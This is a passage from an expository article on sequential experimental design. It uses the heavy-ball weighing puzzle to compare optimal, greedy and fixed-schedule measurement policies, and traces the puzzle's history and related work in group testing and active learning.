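| 5 | 1.000 | 1.522 | 2.522 | 0.800 |

The best first weighing is three balls against three. With probability 0.6 one pan sinks, leaving three candidates, and the second weighing identifies the heavy ball. With probability 0.4 the pans balance, leaving four candidates. With only one weighing left, the two four-ball plans are no longer tied, and one against one is better. If the pans balance again, the heavy ball is one of the two that have never been weighed, and the experimenter can't tell which. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the experimenter finds the heavy ball with probability 0.8. The unresolved case leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, which gives the expected 0.2 bits in the table.

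Weighing four balls against four gains only 0.049 bits less from the first weighing than three against three. But it leaves four candidates with probability 0.8, twice as often as three against three does. In half of those cases, the second weighing will leave two balls that the experimenter can't tell apart. The total gain from both weighings is therefore 0.2 bits lower, and the experimenter finds the ball only six times in ten.

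No plan can gain more than 3.122 bits on average. Two weighings can produce at most 3 × 3 = 9 different series of readings, so at least two of the ten balls must share a series. If one of those two is the heavy ball, which has probability 2/10, the experimenter finishes with at least 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is therefore at least 0.2 bits under any policy, and starting by weighing three balls against three achieves this minimum.

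If the experimenter has a third weighing, all five openings yield the full 3.322 bits, because each leaves at most eight candidates and two more weighings can identify one ball among eight. With only two weighings, the best and worst openings differ by 0.951 bits.

### How many weighings are needed

For ten balls, the best totals are 1.571 bits with one weighing, 3.122 with two and 3.322 with three, so identifying the ball for certain takes three weighings. In general, the smallest sufficient number is

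N = ⌈log₃ n⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In other words, N is the smallest whole number for which 3^N is at least n. The proof has two halves.

**Fewer weighings are not enough.** Under any policy, the position of the heavy ball determines the first reading, which determines the second weighing, and so on, so each position leads to one series of readings. If two positions lead to the same series, the experimenter can't tell which of the two balls is heavy. N weighings with three possible readings each allow at most 3^N series, so n can't be larger than 3^N. Edsger Dijkstra used this counting argument in his note *The marked coins and the scale*.

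**N weighings are enough if n is at most 3^N.** The experimenter divides the balls into three groups as equally as possible, with two groups of the same size to go on the pans. Sniedovich (2003), in *OR/MS Games*, gives the exact sizes. If n = 3q + b, where the remainder b is 0, 1 or 2, each pan gets q balls when b is 0 or 1, and q + 1 balls when b is 2. Every possible reading narrows the candidates to one of the three groups, and the largest group has n/3 balls, rounded up. Since n/3 is at most 3^{N−1}, which is a whole number, the largest group also has at most 3^{N−1} balls. The experimenter now faces the same problem with N − 1 weighings left. Repeating the step N times leaves at most 3⁰ = 1 candidate.

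With twenty balls, for example, the recipe is to put seven on each pan and leave six on the table. This weighing narrows the candidates to seven or six. The experimenter then weighs two of them against two others, which leaves two or three candidates if there were seven and two if there were six. A third weighing finds the heavy ball.

Loxley and Cheung reach the same number by dividing entropies. Finding the heavy ball takes log₂ n bits, a weighing yields at most log₂ 3, and the ratio is log₃ n. This shows that fewer weighings can't be enough, but it doesn't prove that ⌈log₃ n⌉ will be, because weighings may yield less than the maximum. Most weighings in the twenty-ball plan yield less than the maximum of 1.585 bits. The plan still succeeds because three weighings could yield up to 4.755 bits, and finding the heavy ball takes only 4.322.

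Sniedovich arrives at the formula through a different dynamic program, which counts weighings instead of bits and assumes the worst reading every time. If f(n) is the number of weighings needed for n candidates and y is the number of balls on each pan, then

f(n) = 1 + min over y of f(max(y, n − 2y)), with f(1) = 0.

Sniedovich also lists every opening that is optimal in this sense for up to thirty balls. For nine balls, the only optimal opening is three against three, and for 27 it is nine against nine. For ten or 28 balls, any opening is optimal. The choice gradually narrows to a single opening as the number of balls increases to the next power of three.

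Sniedovich leaves a formula for this range as an exercise, and the proof above supplies one. If N is the smallest number of weighings that suffices, an opening with y balls on each pan is optimal as long as neither y nor n − 2y exceeds 3^{N−1}. For twenty balls and three weighings, neither y nor 20 − 2y may exceed nine, so y can be 6, 7, 8 or 9. Maximising the total information from the three weighings gives the same list, because the total reaches log₂ n only if every series of readings leaves one candidate.

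The near-thirds recipe works because each candidate ball corresponds to one possible answer. In other weighing puzzles, the experimenter should still try to split the possible *answers* into thirds, which can mean putting very few objects on the balance. In *Coins of Three Different Weights*, Khovanova and Knop (2014) consider how to sort n coins that each have one of three weights. Two coins have nine possible combinations of weights, and weighing one against the other splits these evenly, with three for each reading. Weighing two coins against two involves 81 combinations, and the pans balance in only 15 of them, assuming that they balance only when both hold the same mix of weights. The more coins on the pans, the less likely they are to balance, so the best first weighing is one coin against one, however many coins there are.

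### Guessing a number

The base of the logarithm comes from the three readings of the balance. Loxley and Cheung show this with a guessing game. Someone picks a whole number at random from 0 to n − 1, and a guesser tries to identify it by asking whether it lies in a certain range. If x numbers are still possible and the range covers u of them, the answer is yes with probability u/x, which leaves u numbers, and otherwise no, which leaves x − u. The recurrence is

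J_k(x) = max over u of { (u/x) [log₂ (x/u) + J_{k+1}(u)] + ((x − u)/x) [log₂ (x/(x − u)) + J_{k+1}(x − u)] }.

With one question left, two numbers are worth 1 bit. Three numbers are worth only 0.918 bits, because the best question separates one number from the other two, and two times in three the guesser is left with the pair. With two questions left and four numbers, there are two kinds of opening. Asking about two of the numbers gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Asking about a single number gives 0.811 bits immediately and another 0.918 bits with probability 3/4, for a total of 1.5 bits. (Asking about three numbers is the same question with the answers reversed.)

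So four numbers have only one kind of optimal first question, an even split, whereas four balls had two kinds of optimal first weighing. Two yes/no answers can form only four series, just enough to tell four numbers apart, so each question must split the remaining numbers evenly.

The proof for the balance also works here with halves in place of thirds, and the number of questions needed is ⌈log₂ n⌉. The guesser achieves this by halving the range with each question, as in binary search. A million possibilities require 20 questions, while finding one heavy ball among a million with a balance takes 13 weighings.

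### The history of the puzzle

Khovanova (2013), in *Parallel Weighings*, traces the first publication of the heavy-ball problem to E. D. Schell, in the January 1945 issue of the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Khovanova recalls having assumed that the problem was thousands of years old.

McDonnell (2002), in *The Counterfeit Coin Problem*, quotes Schell's wording, which differs slightly from the usual version. At most one of eight coins is light, and the solver has two weighings to find out whether there is a light coin and, if so, which one. There are nine possible answers, because all the coins may be genuine. McDonnell's solution weighs three coins against three and then compares two coins from the suspect group. This is the nine-ball plan without the ninth ball, so two balanced weighings mean that there is no light coin, rather than that the ball left off the balance is the odd one.

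A harder version with twelve coins, in which the odd one may be heavier or lighter, appeared at almost the same time. R. L. Goodstein's 1945 note "Find the penny" contains an erroneous solution, according to Khovanova. In 1946 the physicist Freeman Dyson published a solution in the *Mathematical Gazette*. R-bloggers' *Dyson’s Algorithm for the Twelve Coins Problem* explains that Dyson fixed all three weighings in advance and showed that twelve coins are the most that three weighings can handle. Cedric Smith published another article on the puzzle in the same journal in 1947, a year before Shannon's paper on information.

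In 1955, Bellman contributed a problem to Bellman and Stein's *Research Problems* about separating the k defective coins in a set of N from the rest. He sought the procedures that need the fewest weighings and those that take the least time on average. He distinguished the case where the defective coins all have the same weight from the case where their weights all differ, and regarded the problem as an instance of sorting objects by testing their properties.

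The heavy-ball problem is the case k = 1, and it is much easier than the others. Suppose that two of nine balls are heavy, with the same weight. There are 36 possible pairs, and weighing three balls against three divides them evenly, 12 for each reading. But if the left pan sinks, either both heavy balls are on it (3 pairs) or one is on it and the other was not weighed (9 pairs). A count of suspects no longer describes this situation, so the planner must track the kinds of pairs that remain, and the table of values becomes much larger.

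Bellman and Gluss (1961) addressed these larger tables, for two or more defective coins, in *On Various Versions of the Defective Coin Problem*. They gave a systematic way to find both optimal and suboptimal policies by dynamic programming and illustrated it with results from a digital computer. Gluss then added information theory to the method and, in *A Method for Obtaining Suboptimal Group-Testing Policies Using Dynamic Programming* (1963), applied the combination to group testing, in which one test examines several items together.

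When more than one item is defective, counting the possible outcomes can underestimate the number of tests needed. Karpelevitch (2026), in *Certified exact bounds for adaptive quantitative group testing with two defectives*, studies a population with exactly two defective items. Each test reports how many of the two are in a chosen subset, so it has three possible results, like a balance. Two tests have nine possible series of results, and four items form only six pairs, but two tests can't always identify the defective pair. If the experimenter tests two of the four items and the result is 1, four pairs remain, too many for one test. If the experimenter tests a single item and the result is 1, the other defective item is one of the remaining three. A second test can't always identify it, because the test has only two possible results, depending on whether it includes the other defective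 item.

This gap remains with more items. Among 192 items there are 18,336 pairs, fewer than the 19,683 series of results that nine tests allow. But Karpelevitch shows that nine tests can handle at most 112 items, and that 192 is the maximum for ten. Proving that no strategy handles 193 items in ten tests required a computer to check every possible first test and its consequences. The maximum for eleven tests is still unknown, though Karpelevitch gives a strategy that works for 328 items.

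## Simpler rules: the best next measurement, or a schedule fixed in advance

Backward induction finds the best policy, but the experimenter must first compute a value for every state that might arise. Two simpler approaches, the greedy rule and a fixed schedule, avoid most of this work. Huan and Marzouk obtain both by restricting the dynamic program. The greedy rule leaves out the value of future states, and a fixed schedule is a policy whose measurement at each stage does not depend on the state. Neither can gain more information on average than the best policy, but in some problems one or both gain just as much.

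### Lindley's rule and MacKay's advice

In 1956, Lindley proposed performing the experiment with the largest expected gain in information, and continuing to experiment until the total gain reaches a level set beforehand. The physicist David MacKay later gave a version that is easier to apply. As Loxley and Cheung report it, the rule is to choose each measurement so that its possible outcomes are as close to equally likely as possible. This matches Lindley's rule when the instrument is accurate, because the expected gain is then the entropy of the outcome.

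In the heavy-ball problem, MacKay's advice means dividing the candidates as evenly as possible among the left pan, the right pan and the table. The proof that ⌈log₃ n⌉ weighings are enough uses this division, so a greedy experimenter never needs more.

The greedy rule requires little computation. With 20 possible measurements and five stages, an experimenter calculates at most 20 expected gains at each stage, or 100 in all, and only for situations that actually occur. If each measurement has two outcomes, a complete plan has to cover 40⁵ histories, about 102 million, unless many of them lead to the same state.

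A greedy experimenter also doesn't need to know the horizon, which is useful when the budget might run out early.

### When the greedy rule is optimal

*Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) identifies a large class of problems in which looking ahead gains nothing. In these problems, someone tries to locate a target, such as a point on a line, by asking whether it lies in a chosen set. The answers can be wrong, but the chance of an error can depend only on whether the true answer is yes or no, so earlier questions and answers don't affect it.

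Suppose the chosen set has probability u of containing the target. Let f₁ be the distribution of the answer heard when the true answer is yes, and f₀ the distribution when it is no. The expected gain is then

φ(u) = H(u f₁ + (1 − u) f₀) − u H(f₁) − (1 − u) H(f₀).

This is the entropy of the answer minus the part that comes from errors, and it depends on the question only through u. Its maximum, C, is the *capacity* of the noisy channel and is reached at some probability u*. The target's position is continuous and the questioner may ask about any finite union of intervals, so a set with probability exactly u* exists whatever the earlier answers were.

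The greedy rule is optimal because it gains C with every question, and no question can gain more, so N questions can't gain more than NC. Jedynak and colleagues prove this by backward induction, and find that the lowest expected entropy after N questions is H(p₀) − NC, where p₀ is the prior. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, u* is 1/2 and C is 0.531 bits, so twenty questions gain 10.6 bits instead of the 20 bits that accurate answers would give.

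Their formula also shows where MacKay's advice fails. Suppose a respondent always says "no" when the true answer is no, but says "yes" only half the time when the true answer is yes. The best question is then whether the target is in a set with probability 0.4. The questioner hears "yes" only one time in five and gains 0.322 bits on average. To make the two answers equally likely, the questioner would have to ask about a set that is certain to contain the target, which would gain nothing.

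Noise can cause the same trouble in practice. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, simulated people choosing between lotteries and tried to work out which of four economic theories explained their choices. Picking the question with the most uncertain answer did significantly worse than picking questions at random, while picking the one with the largest expected information gain did better than random. Lindley's rule is therefore a better choice than the shortcut when outcomes contain errors.

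Jedynak and colleagues warn that their argument doesn't extend easily to a target with a finite number of possible values. Among three equally likely numbers, for instance, no set has probability 1/2. The greedy rule still does well if the questioner can ask about any set of values and the answers are accurate. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) reviews older results showing that the greedy rule then needs at most H + 1 questions on average, where H is the initial entropy, and that no method can average fewer than H. If all the values are equally likely, the greedy rule is optimal.

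*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) contains a similar result for learning someone's preferences by asking them to choose among alternatives. If the questioner can invent whatever alternatives are most useful, every question can reduce the entropy by the same amount, regardless of the earlier questions and answers. In both problems, the current choice doesn't affect how much later questions can reveal, so planning ahead has no benefit. The submarine search is different because the ship's position limits where it can search next.

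### Diminishing returns

Most experimenters have to choose from a limited list of measurements, which may not include one with the ideal probabilities. In many such problems the greedy rule is still provably close to optimal, because each measurement becomes less useful as the experimenter learns more.

Golovin and Krause (2011), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, made this idea precise for choices that depend on earlier outcomes. Let Δ(t | ψ) be the expected increase in the score from taking measurement t when the outcomes seen so far are ψ. The score is *adaptive submodular* if

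Δ(t | ψ) ≥ Δ(t | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the outcomes in ψ and possibly more. In words, no series of further outcomes can make a measurement more valuable than it is now. If, in addition, measurements never lower the expected score, then k greedy measurements achieve at least 1 − 1/e of the expected score of the best policy with k measurements. That is about 63%.

To derive this figure, suppose that the greedy experimenter's score is still below the best policy's expected score. Carrying out the best policy from the beginning would close the gap in k more measurements. By diminishing returns, none of those measurements can be worth more, when its turn comes, than the best measurement available now, so the best measurement available now must close at least 1/k of the gap. After k greedy steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. The guarantee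 is better for short sequences, at 75% for two measurements and 70% for three.

Information in bits doesn't always satisfy the definition, however. With nine balls, weighing ball 1 against ball 2 has an expected gain of 0.986 bits. If the experimenter first weighs balls 1 to 3 against balls 4 to 6 and the left pan sinks, the expected gain from weighing ball 1 against ball 2 rises to 1.585 bits. The gain diminishes only when averaged over the outcomes of the first weighing. The left pan sinks one time in three, and otherwise weighing ball 1 against ball 2 gains nothing, so the average is 0.528 bits.

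Researchers have found several ways around this difficulty.

Golovin and colleagues score a test by the total prior probability of the answers it rules out. This score is adaptive submodular, so a test's expected score never rises as results come in. For example, weighing ball 1 against ball 2 scores 0.370 at the start and 0.222 after the left pan has sunk. For accurate yes/no tests, the test with the highest score also has the largest information gain, since both are highest for the most even split. Golovin and colleagues report that choosing the highest-scoring test each time needs on average at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many tests as the best policy, where p_min is the probability of the least likely answer.

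For 1,000 equally likely answers, that factor is 7.9, which is a weak guarantee. But finding a policy that is always much closer to optimal is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. The greedy rule therefore has about the best worst-case guarantee a fast method can have. The factor grows when some answers are very unlikely. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite an example due to Loveland in which, with n possible answers, the greedy rule needs at least n/16 times as many tests as the best policy. The logarithmic limit implies that the prior in this example must be very uneven.

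*BALAR* (2026) uses greedy information gain to decide which question to put to which user. Its guarantee requires the answers to be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the truth is known, one answer gives no information about another. Greedy questioning then gains at least 1 − 1/e of the information available from the best fixed set of the same number of questions. The average form of diminishing returns is enough to prove this. This result is weaker than Golovin and Krause's because the best fixed set can be much worse than the best policy.

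**Limits on the noise.** *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) shows that the greedy rule gains nearly the maximum information even when the noise is *persistent*, meaning that repeating a test repeats the same error. The result again assumes that the outcomes are conditionally independent given the unknown. It also assumes that the noise leaves different true readings sufficiently distinguishable, as measured by a *separability* parameter. This second assumption is necessary in some cases, because the greedy rule can fail to choose informative tests when separability is too low.

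Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that, until the experimenter knows the answer, there is always a yes/no test whose probability of "yes" is within δ of 1/2. If the tests are accurate and the answer initially has H bits of entropy, the greedy rule needs at most H/h(1/2 + δ) tests on average, where h(p) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability p. This is because each test yields at least h(1/2 + δ) bits on average, and there are only H bits to gain.

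This bound is often much tighter than the logarithmic one. Even if the best available test has a 90% chance of "yes", the greedy rule needs at most 2.13 times H tests. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that δ was 0.22 for a collection of bird images and 0.17 for one of animal images, which puts the greedy rule within 17% and 9% of the lower limit. An experimenter can check this condition while working by seeing how evenly each chosen test splits the remaining probability. If each answer has a probability ε of being wrong, the bound becomes H/(h(1/2 + δ) − h(ε)).

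*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) extends the guarantee to scores that only approximately have diminishing returns. It measures how far a score departs from diminishing returns, and the guarantee weakens as the departure grows.

All of these guarantees assume that the experimenter can take any remaining measurement at any stage, so they don't apply to a ship or robot whose position limits what it can measure next.

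### A case in which the greedy rule does badly

Golovin and colleagues also constructed a family of problems in which greedy information gain performs very badly, even though every test is accurate and always available. The story below has the same structure as their example.

An experimenter wants to identify one of 1,024 equally likely items, each labelled with ten binary digits. An instrument can read any one digit of the unknown item's label, but with probability 1/2 it is wired backwards and shows every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. A calibration test reveals which way it is wired. The experimenter can also run a slow test of whether the unknown item is one particular item.

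A sensible experimenter calibrates the instrument and then reads the ten digits, which takes eleven tests. A greedy experimenter never does this, because neither calibrating nor reading a digit has any expected gain on its own. Calibration gives no information about the item, and the experimenter can't interpret a digit without knowing how the instrument is wired. Checking a single item has an expected gain of 0.011 bits, so the greedy experimenter does that, and then faces the same choice with 1,023 items. This takes about 512 tests on average.

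The greedy rule needs at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many tests as the best policy in this family, where n is the number of combinations of item and wiring. For n = 2,048, that is about 47 times.

The tests in this example become more valuable in combination, the opposite of diminishing returns. They also violate conditional independence, because someone who knew the item but not the wiring could deduce the next reading from the one before. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) describes a medical version of the problem. A doctor wants to choose the best treatment, but the tests measure the patient's underlying condition. The results may be independent given the condition but dependent given the treatment, because several conditions can call for the same treatment. When tests are dependent in this way, the greedy rule can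 do arbitrarily badly.

One remedy is to include the wiring in the unknown. Calibration then gives 1 bit, as does reading any digit, and the greedy experimenter identifies the item in eleven tests. But enlarging the unknown can also increase the number of tests needed. In another of Golovin and colleagues' examples, there are n equally likely possibilities, each test checks one of them, and the experimenter only wants to know whether the last one is true. Testing the last one would answer the question, but an experimenter who tries to identify the exact possibility has no reason to start there and may need about n/2 tests.

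Golovin and colleagues' solution keeps the greedy procedure but changes the score. They list every pair of possibilities that lead to different answers and weight each pair by the product of its two probabilities. A test eliminates a pair if it rules out at least one of its members, and at each step the experimenter takes the test expected to eliminate the most weight. Calibrating the instrument now scores well because it rules out half the combinations of item and wiring. This score is adaptive submodular, and the experimenter needs on average at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many tests as the best policy.

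The failure of ordinary information gain may be uncommon in practice. In the lottery simulations, a fast approximation to the new score beat information gain when the parameters of the economic theories were known, but information gain did marginally better when they were uncertain. The calibration example is still a useful warning because real instruments need calibration. The greedy rule is suspect whenever a preparatory measurement has no value of its own.

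### Nine balls without feedback

In the heavy-ball problem, a fixed schedule does almost as well as an adaptive one, even though the experimenter can't use earlier results to choose later measurements.

Each of the nine balls gets a different two-digit label in base 3, from 00 to 22. In the first weighing, balls whose first digit is 0 go in the left pan, those with a 1 go in the right pan, and those with a 2 stay on the table. The second weighing follows the same rule with the second digit.

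| Weighing | Left pan | Right pan | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 00, 01, 02 | 10, 11, 12 | 20, 21, 22 |
| Second | 00, 10, 20 | 01, 11, 21 | 02, 12, 22 |

The two readings give the label of the heavy ball. If the left pan sinks in the first weighing and the pans balance in the second, the digits are 0 and 2, so ball 02 is heavy. Two weighings are always enough, as they are for an experimenter who can choose the second weighing after seeing the first result.

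Feedback adds nothing here because, whatever the first result, the second weighing in the table makes a comparison that an adaptive experimenter would choose. If the left pan sinks in the first weighing, the candidates are 00, 01 and 02, and an adaptive experimenter would compare two of them. The second weighing does this, with 00 on the left pan, 01 on the right and 02 on neither. The other four balls on the pans have normal weight and cancel out. The second weighing also compares two of the three remaining candidates if the right pan sinks or the pans balance in the first weighing.

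The method works for any number of balls. With N weighings, each label has N digits, so there are 3^N labels. Every label except the all-2s label has a partner, formed by swapping its 0s and 1s. An experimenter with fewer than 3^N balls uses as many complete pairs as needed, and adds the all-2s label if the number of balls is odd. Both pans then hold the same number of balls in every weighing. A fixed schedule therefore needs only ⌈log₃ n⌉ weighings for n balls, the same as the best policy.

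Feedback can still reduce the average number of weighings, as it does with four balls. With nine balls, any policy that could give a certain answer early risks needing a third weighing.

The noisy version of twenty questions has a similar schedule, which Jedynak and colleagues call the *dyadic policy*. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and errors are equally common for both answers, the questioner asks about each binary digit of the target's position in turn. Earlier answers give no information about the next digit, so the true answer to each question is yes with the ideal probability of 1/2. The schedule gains C bits per question on average, the same as the best policy.

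The fixed schedule also makes steadier progress. The adaptive alternative is to ask each time whether the target lies below the median of the current posterior. In simulations with one answer in five wrong, the entropy under this adaptive policy varied widely around its average, while under the fixed schedule it fell by exactly the same amount after every answer. But two policies with equal entropy can differ in how accurately they locate the target. The fixed schedule includes only one question about the first digit, so the questioner still has a one-in-five chance of placing the target in the wrong half.

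### When outcomes can't change the plan

Feedback has no value at all if the outcomes never affect which measurement is best. The standard example is a linear model with normally distributed (Gaussian) errors. Suppose the experimenter's prior for a quantity is a normal distribution with variance v, and each reading equals the quantity plus an independent normal error with variance s. After one reading, the posterior variance is

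1/(1/v + 1/s),

and the information gained is ½ log₂ (1 + v/s) bits. Neither formula contains the reading itself. If v = 4 and s = 1, the variance falls to 0.8 and the gain is 1.161 bits, whether the reading was typical or extremely surprising. The reading moves the experimenter's estimate, but has no effect on how uncertain they are.

The same holds for several unknown quantities. *Bounding the Greedy Strategy in Finite-Horizon String Optimization* (2015) gives the posterior entropy as ½ log det P plus a constant, where the matrix P contains the posterior variances and covariances. If a measurement reads the combination a·x with error variance s, the new matrix satisfies

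P_new⁻¹ = P⁻¹ + a aᵀ/s.

The information gained here doesn't depend on the outcomes either, so an experimenter can calculate it for any list of measurements before taking the first one. The best fixed schedule therefore gains as much as the best policy.

The greedy rule can still fall short. Suppose two independent quantities each have variance 1, and measurement errors have variance 0.1. The instrument can read either quantity alone, or 0.8 times their sum. Reading the sum gains 1.893 bits and reading one quantity gains 1.730, so a greedy experimenter reads the sum first. The best second measurement is then one of the single quantities, for a total of 3.228 bits. Reading each quantity once would have gained 3.459 bits. The experimenter therefore needs to plan ahead in this problem, even though the plan doesn't depend on the results. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models*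 (2012) reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of Gaussian problems, and gives special conditions under which the greedy rule is optimal.

All this assumes that the experimenter knows how large the errors are. If the experimenter is unsure, a surprising reading is evidence that the errors are large, and it may change what is worth measuring next.

### When feedback is vital

Suppose someone has to find an unknown number from 1 to 8 and can only ask questions of the form "is it below t?" If they can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, three questions are enough, because they can use binary search.

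Without feedback, it takes seven questions. Only the question "is it below 4?" distinguishes 3 from 4, and each of the other six pairs of neighbours likewise needs its own question. A fixed schedule that is certain to succeed must therefore include all seven. For 1,000 numbers, an adaptive questioner needs 10 questions and a fixed schedule needs 999.

The difficulty comes from being limited to threshold questions, not from the number of possibilities. If the questioner could ask about any set of numbers, three fixed questions about binary digits would be enough to identify one of eight numbers. Each digit question splits every range that could still contain the number, whereas a threshold question splits only one, and the questioner can't tell in advance which range will contain it.

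Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin (2026), in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*, measure the value of feedback as the expected score of the best policy minus that of the best fixed schedule. This difference can't be negative, because a fixed schedule is a policy that ignores the outcomes. It also has an upper limit, because no policy can score higher than someone who already knows the answer and chooses the measurements that will reveal it.

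With two threshold questions and eight numbers, the best fixed schedule divides the numbers into groups of three, three and two, and gains 1.561 bits. The best policy gains 2 bits, so feedback is worth 0.439 bits. Someone who knew the number was 6 could ask whether it is below 6 and whether it is below 7, which would reveal all 3 bits. The upper limit on the value of feedback is therefore 3 − 1.561 = 1.439 bits, more than three times its actual value. Keshvari and colleagues found that this limit can be a poor guide to designing equipment. In a simulated radar search, the antenna design with the highest limit had an adaptive score 2.8 times lower than the best design's.

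The greedy rule works perfectly with threshold questions, halving the range each time and finding the number in three questions. With nine balls, both the greedy rule and the fixed schedule are optimal. In the Gaussian example with two quantities, the best fixed schedule is optimal but the greedy rule isn't. The two simplifications fail for different reasons, so an experimenter who can't compute a full plan should consider which failure the problem is likely to cause.

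### What a fixed schedule saves

The main practical advantage of a fixed schedule is that the measurements can run at the same time. With enough equipment, five week-long measurements take one week if scheduled in advance, but five weeks if chosen adaptively.

Sometimes this speed does not reduce the information gained. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) considers several people who answer questions about a target's position with different error rates. The questioner can ask them one at a time and adapt to each answer, or ask them all at once. The best version of each method reduces the entropy by the same amount on average. As *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) explains, that amount is the sum of the respondents' individual capacities.

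In other problems, simpler rules sacrifice only a modest amount of information. *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014) studies the search for several hidden objects, where each question reveals how many of them lie in a chosen set. A fixed schedule based on repeated halving achieves at least half of the best possible reduction in entropy. The greedy rule does better, but the fixed schedule is easier to carry out because the experimenter knows every question in advance.

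An experimenter can also compromise by working in rounds, running several measurements together and looking at the results before choosing the next group. In the threshold problem with eight numbers, one round requires seven questions, two rounds require four, and three rounds require three. With two rounds, the questioner can first ask about the thresholds 3, 5 and 7, which narrows the number to a pair, then ask one more question to separate the pair. If time matters more than the number of questions, two rounds may be the best choice.

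Finding a good fixed schedule can be hard. With 20 possible measurements and five places in the schedule, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible schedules, and the experimenter has to average the value of each one over all its possible outcomes. A common shortcut is to build the schedule greedily, at each step adding the measurement that provides the most information beyond those already chosen. Huan and Marzouk distinguish this from the greedy rule with feedback, because the experimenter sees no outcomes while building the schedule.

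According to *Nonlinear Bayesian optimal experimental design using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2024), choosing k measurements from n in this way takes on the order of nk estimates of mutual information. Each estimate has a simple formula if all the quantities are jointly normal. Otherwise it can be difficult, and it gets harder as the list of measurements grows, because the experimenter has to consider the joint distribution of all the outcomes. A greedy experimenter with feedback already knows the earlier outcomes, so they have to average over only the next one.

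## What to maximise: information, number of measurements, or the value of a decision

With five balls and two weighings, an experimenter can start by weighing one ball against one, or two against two. Both openings guarantee finding the heavy ball by the second weighing, so both plans gain log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits. Maximising total information therefore gives no reason to prefer either plan, although one of them needs fewer weighings on average.

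All plans that are certain to identify one ball among n within the horizon tie in this way. They leave no uncertainty at the end, so each gains exactly log₂ n bits, whether it often finishes early or always uses every weighing. This is why the two four-ball plans tied.

The tie follows from a property that a measure of information ought to have. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, require that the order in which someone reads several pieces of news should not change the total on average. Some plausible measures fail this requirement, such as scoring each step by how far it moves the probability of "yes". Under this score, learning the answer from a starting point of 50% earns 0.5. A noisy test that first moves the probability to 25% or 75%, followed by a test that settles the question, earns 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 on average. A planner using this score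 would therefore add pointless noisy tests. Counting in bits avoids the problem, because the average total depends only on the beliefs at the start and the end, not on the number of measurements in between.

### The fewest weighings on average

An experimenter who is short of time or pays for each weighing can count weighings instead. If F(n) is the average number that the best policy needs for n candidates, and y is again the number of balls on each pan, Sniedovich's recurrence is

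F(n) = 1 + min over y of [ (2y/n) F(y) + ((n − 2y)/n) F(n − 2y) ], with F(1) = 0.

The 1 counts the next weighing, and the other two terms cover the cases where a pan sinks and where the pans balance. The recurrence has no horizon because the experimenter continues until one candidate remains. Each value depends only on the values for smaller numbers, so the values can be calculated in order, starting from F(1).

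Two or three candidates take one weighing, so F(2) = F(3) = 1. For five candidates there are two possible openings:

- One against one: 1 + (2/5 × 0) + (3/5 × 1) = 1.6 weighings.
- Two against two: 1 + (4/5 × 1) + (1/5 × 0) = 1.8 weighings.

Under the greedy rule, the first weighing is two balls against two, which gains 1.522 bits, compared with 1.371 for one against one. But two against two finds the heavy ball at the first weighing only one time in five, and otherwise leaves a pair. One against one finds it two times in five, and otherwise leaves three candidates. Three candidates leave more uncertainty than two, but one more weighing settles either case.

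With seven balls, the best first weighing puts more balls on the balance than the greedy one. The greedy rule again gives two against two, which gains 1.557 bits but always requires a second weighing. Three against three gains only 1.449 bits, but one time in seven the pans balance and the ball left on the table must be the heavy one, so the average number of weighings is 13/7, or 1.857.

| Candidates | Greedy opening (balls on each pan) | Average weighings under the greedy rule | Best opening for the average | Lowest average | Fewest weighings that guarantee success |
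|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.857 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 2.364 | 3 | 2.273 | 3 |
| 18 | 6 | 3 | 5 or 7 | 2.778 | 3 |

Six balls take more weighings on average than seven. The pans must hold equal numbers, so the experimenter can't leave exactly one of six balls on the table unless they can borrow a ball known to be normal.

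The lower limit of log₃ n weighings follows from the most information one weighing can give, and it also applies to the average number of weighings. The limit is 1.465 for five balls and 1.771 for seven, a little below the best averages of 1.6 and 1.857.

### The average and the worst case

Someone with a firm deadline cares more about the largest number of weighings a plan might need. Splitting the candidates into thirds is always optimal by that standard, but it needn't be optimal on average. With 18 balls, weighing six against six always leaves six candidates, which take two more weighings on average, for a total of three. Weighing five against five leaves five candidates or eight, and the average is

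1 + (10/18 × 1.6) + (8/18 × 2) = 2.778.

This plan never needs more than three weighings either, so nothing is lost by choosing it over an even split.

In Sniedovich's tables, every number of balls up to 30 has at least one opening that is optimal for both the average and the worst case. An experimenter who looks only at the average can still choose an opening with a worse worst case. For six balls, all three openings average two weighings. Starting with two against two or three against three always takes exactly two weighings in total, while starting with one against one takes one, two or three with equal probability. An experimenter with a deadline can restrict the recurrence for F to openings that meet the deadline and minimise the average among those.

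### Information that changes no choice

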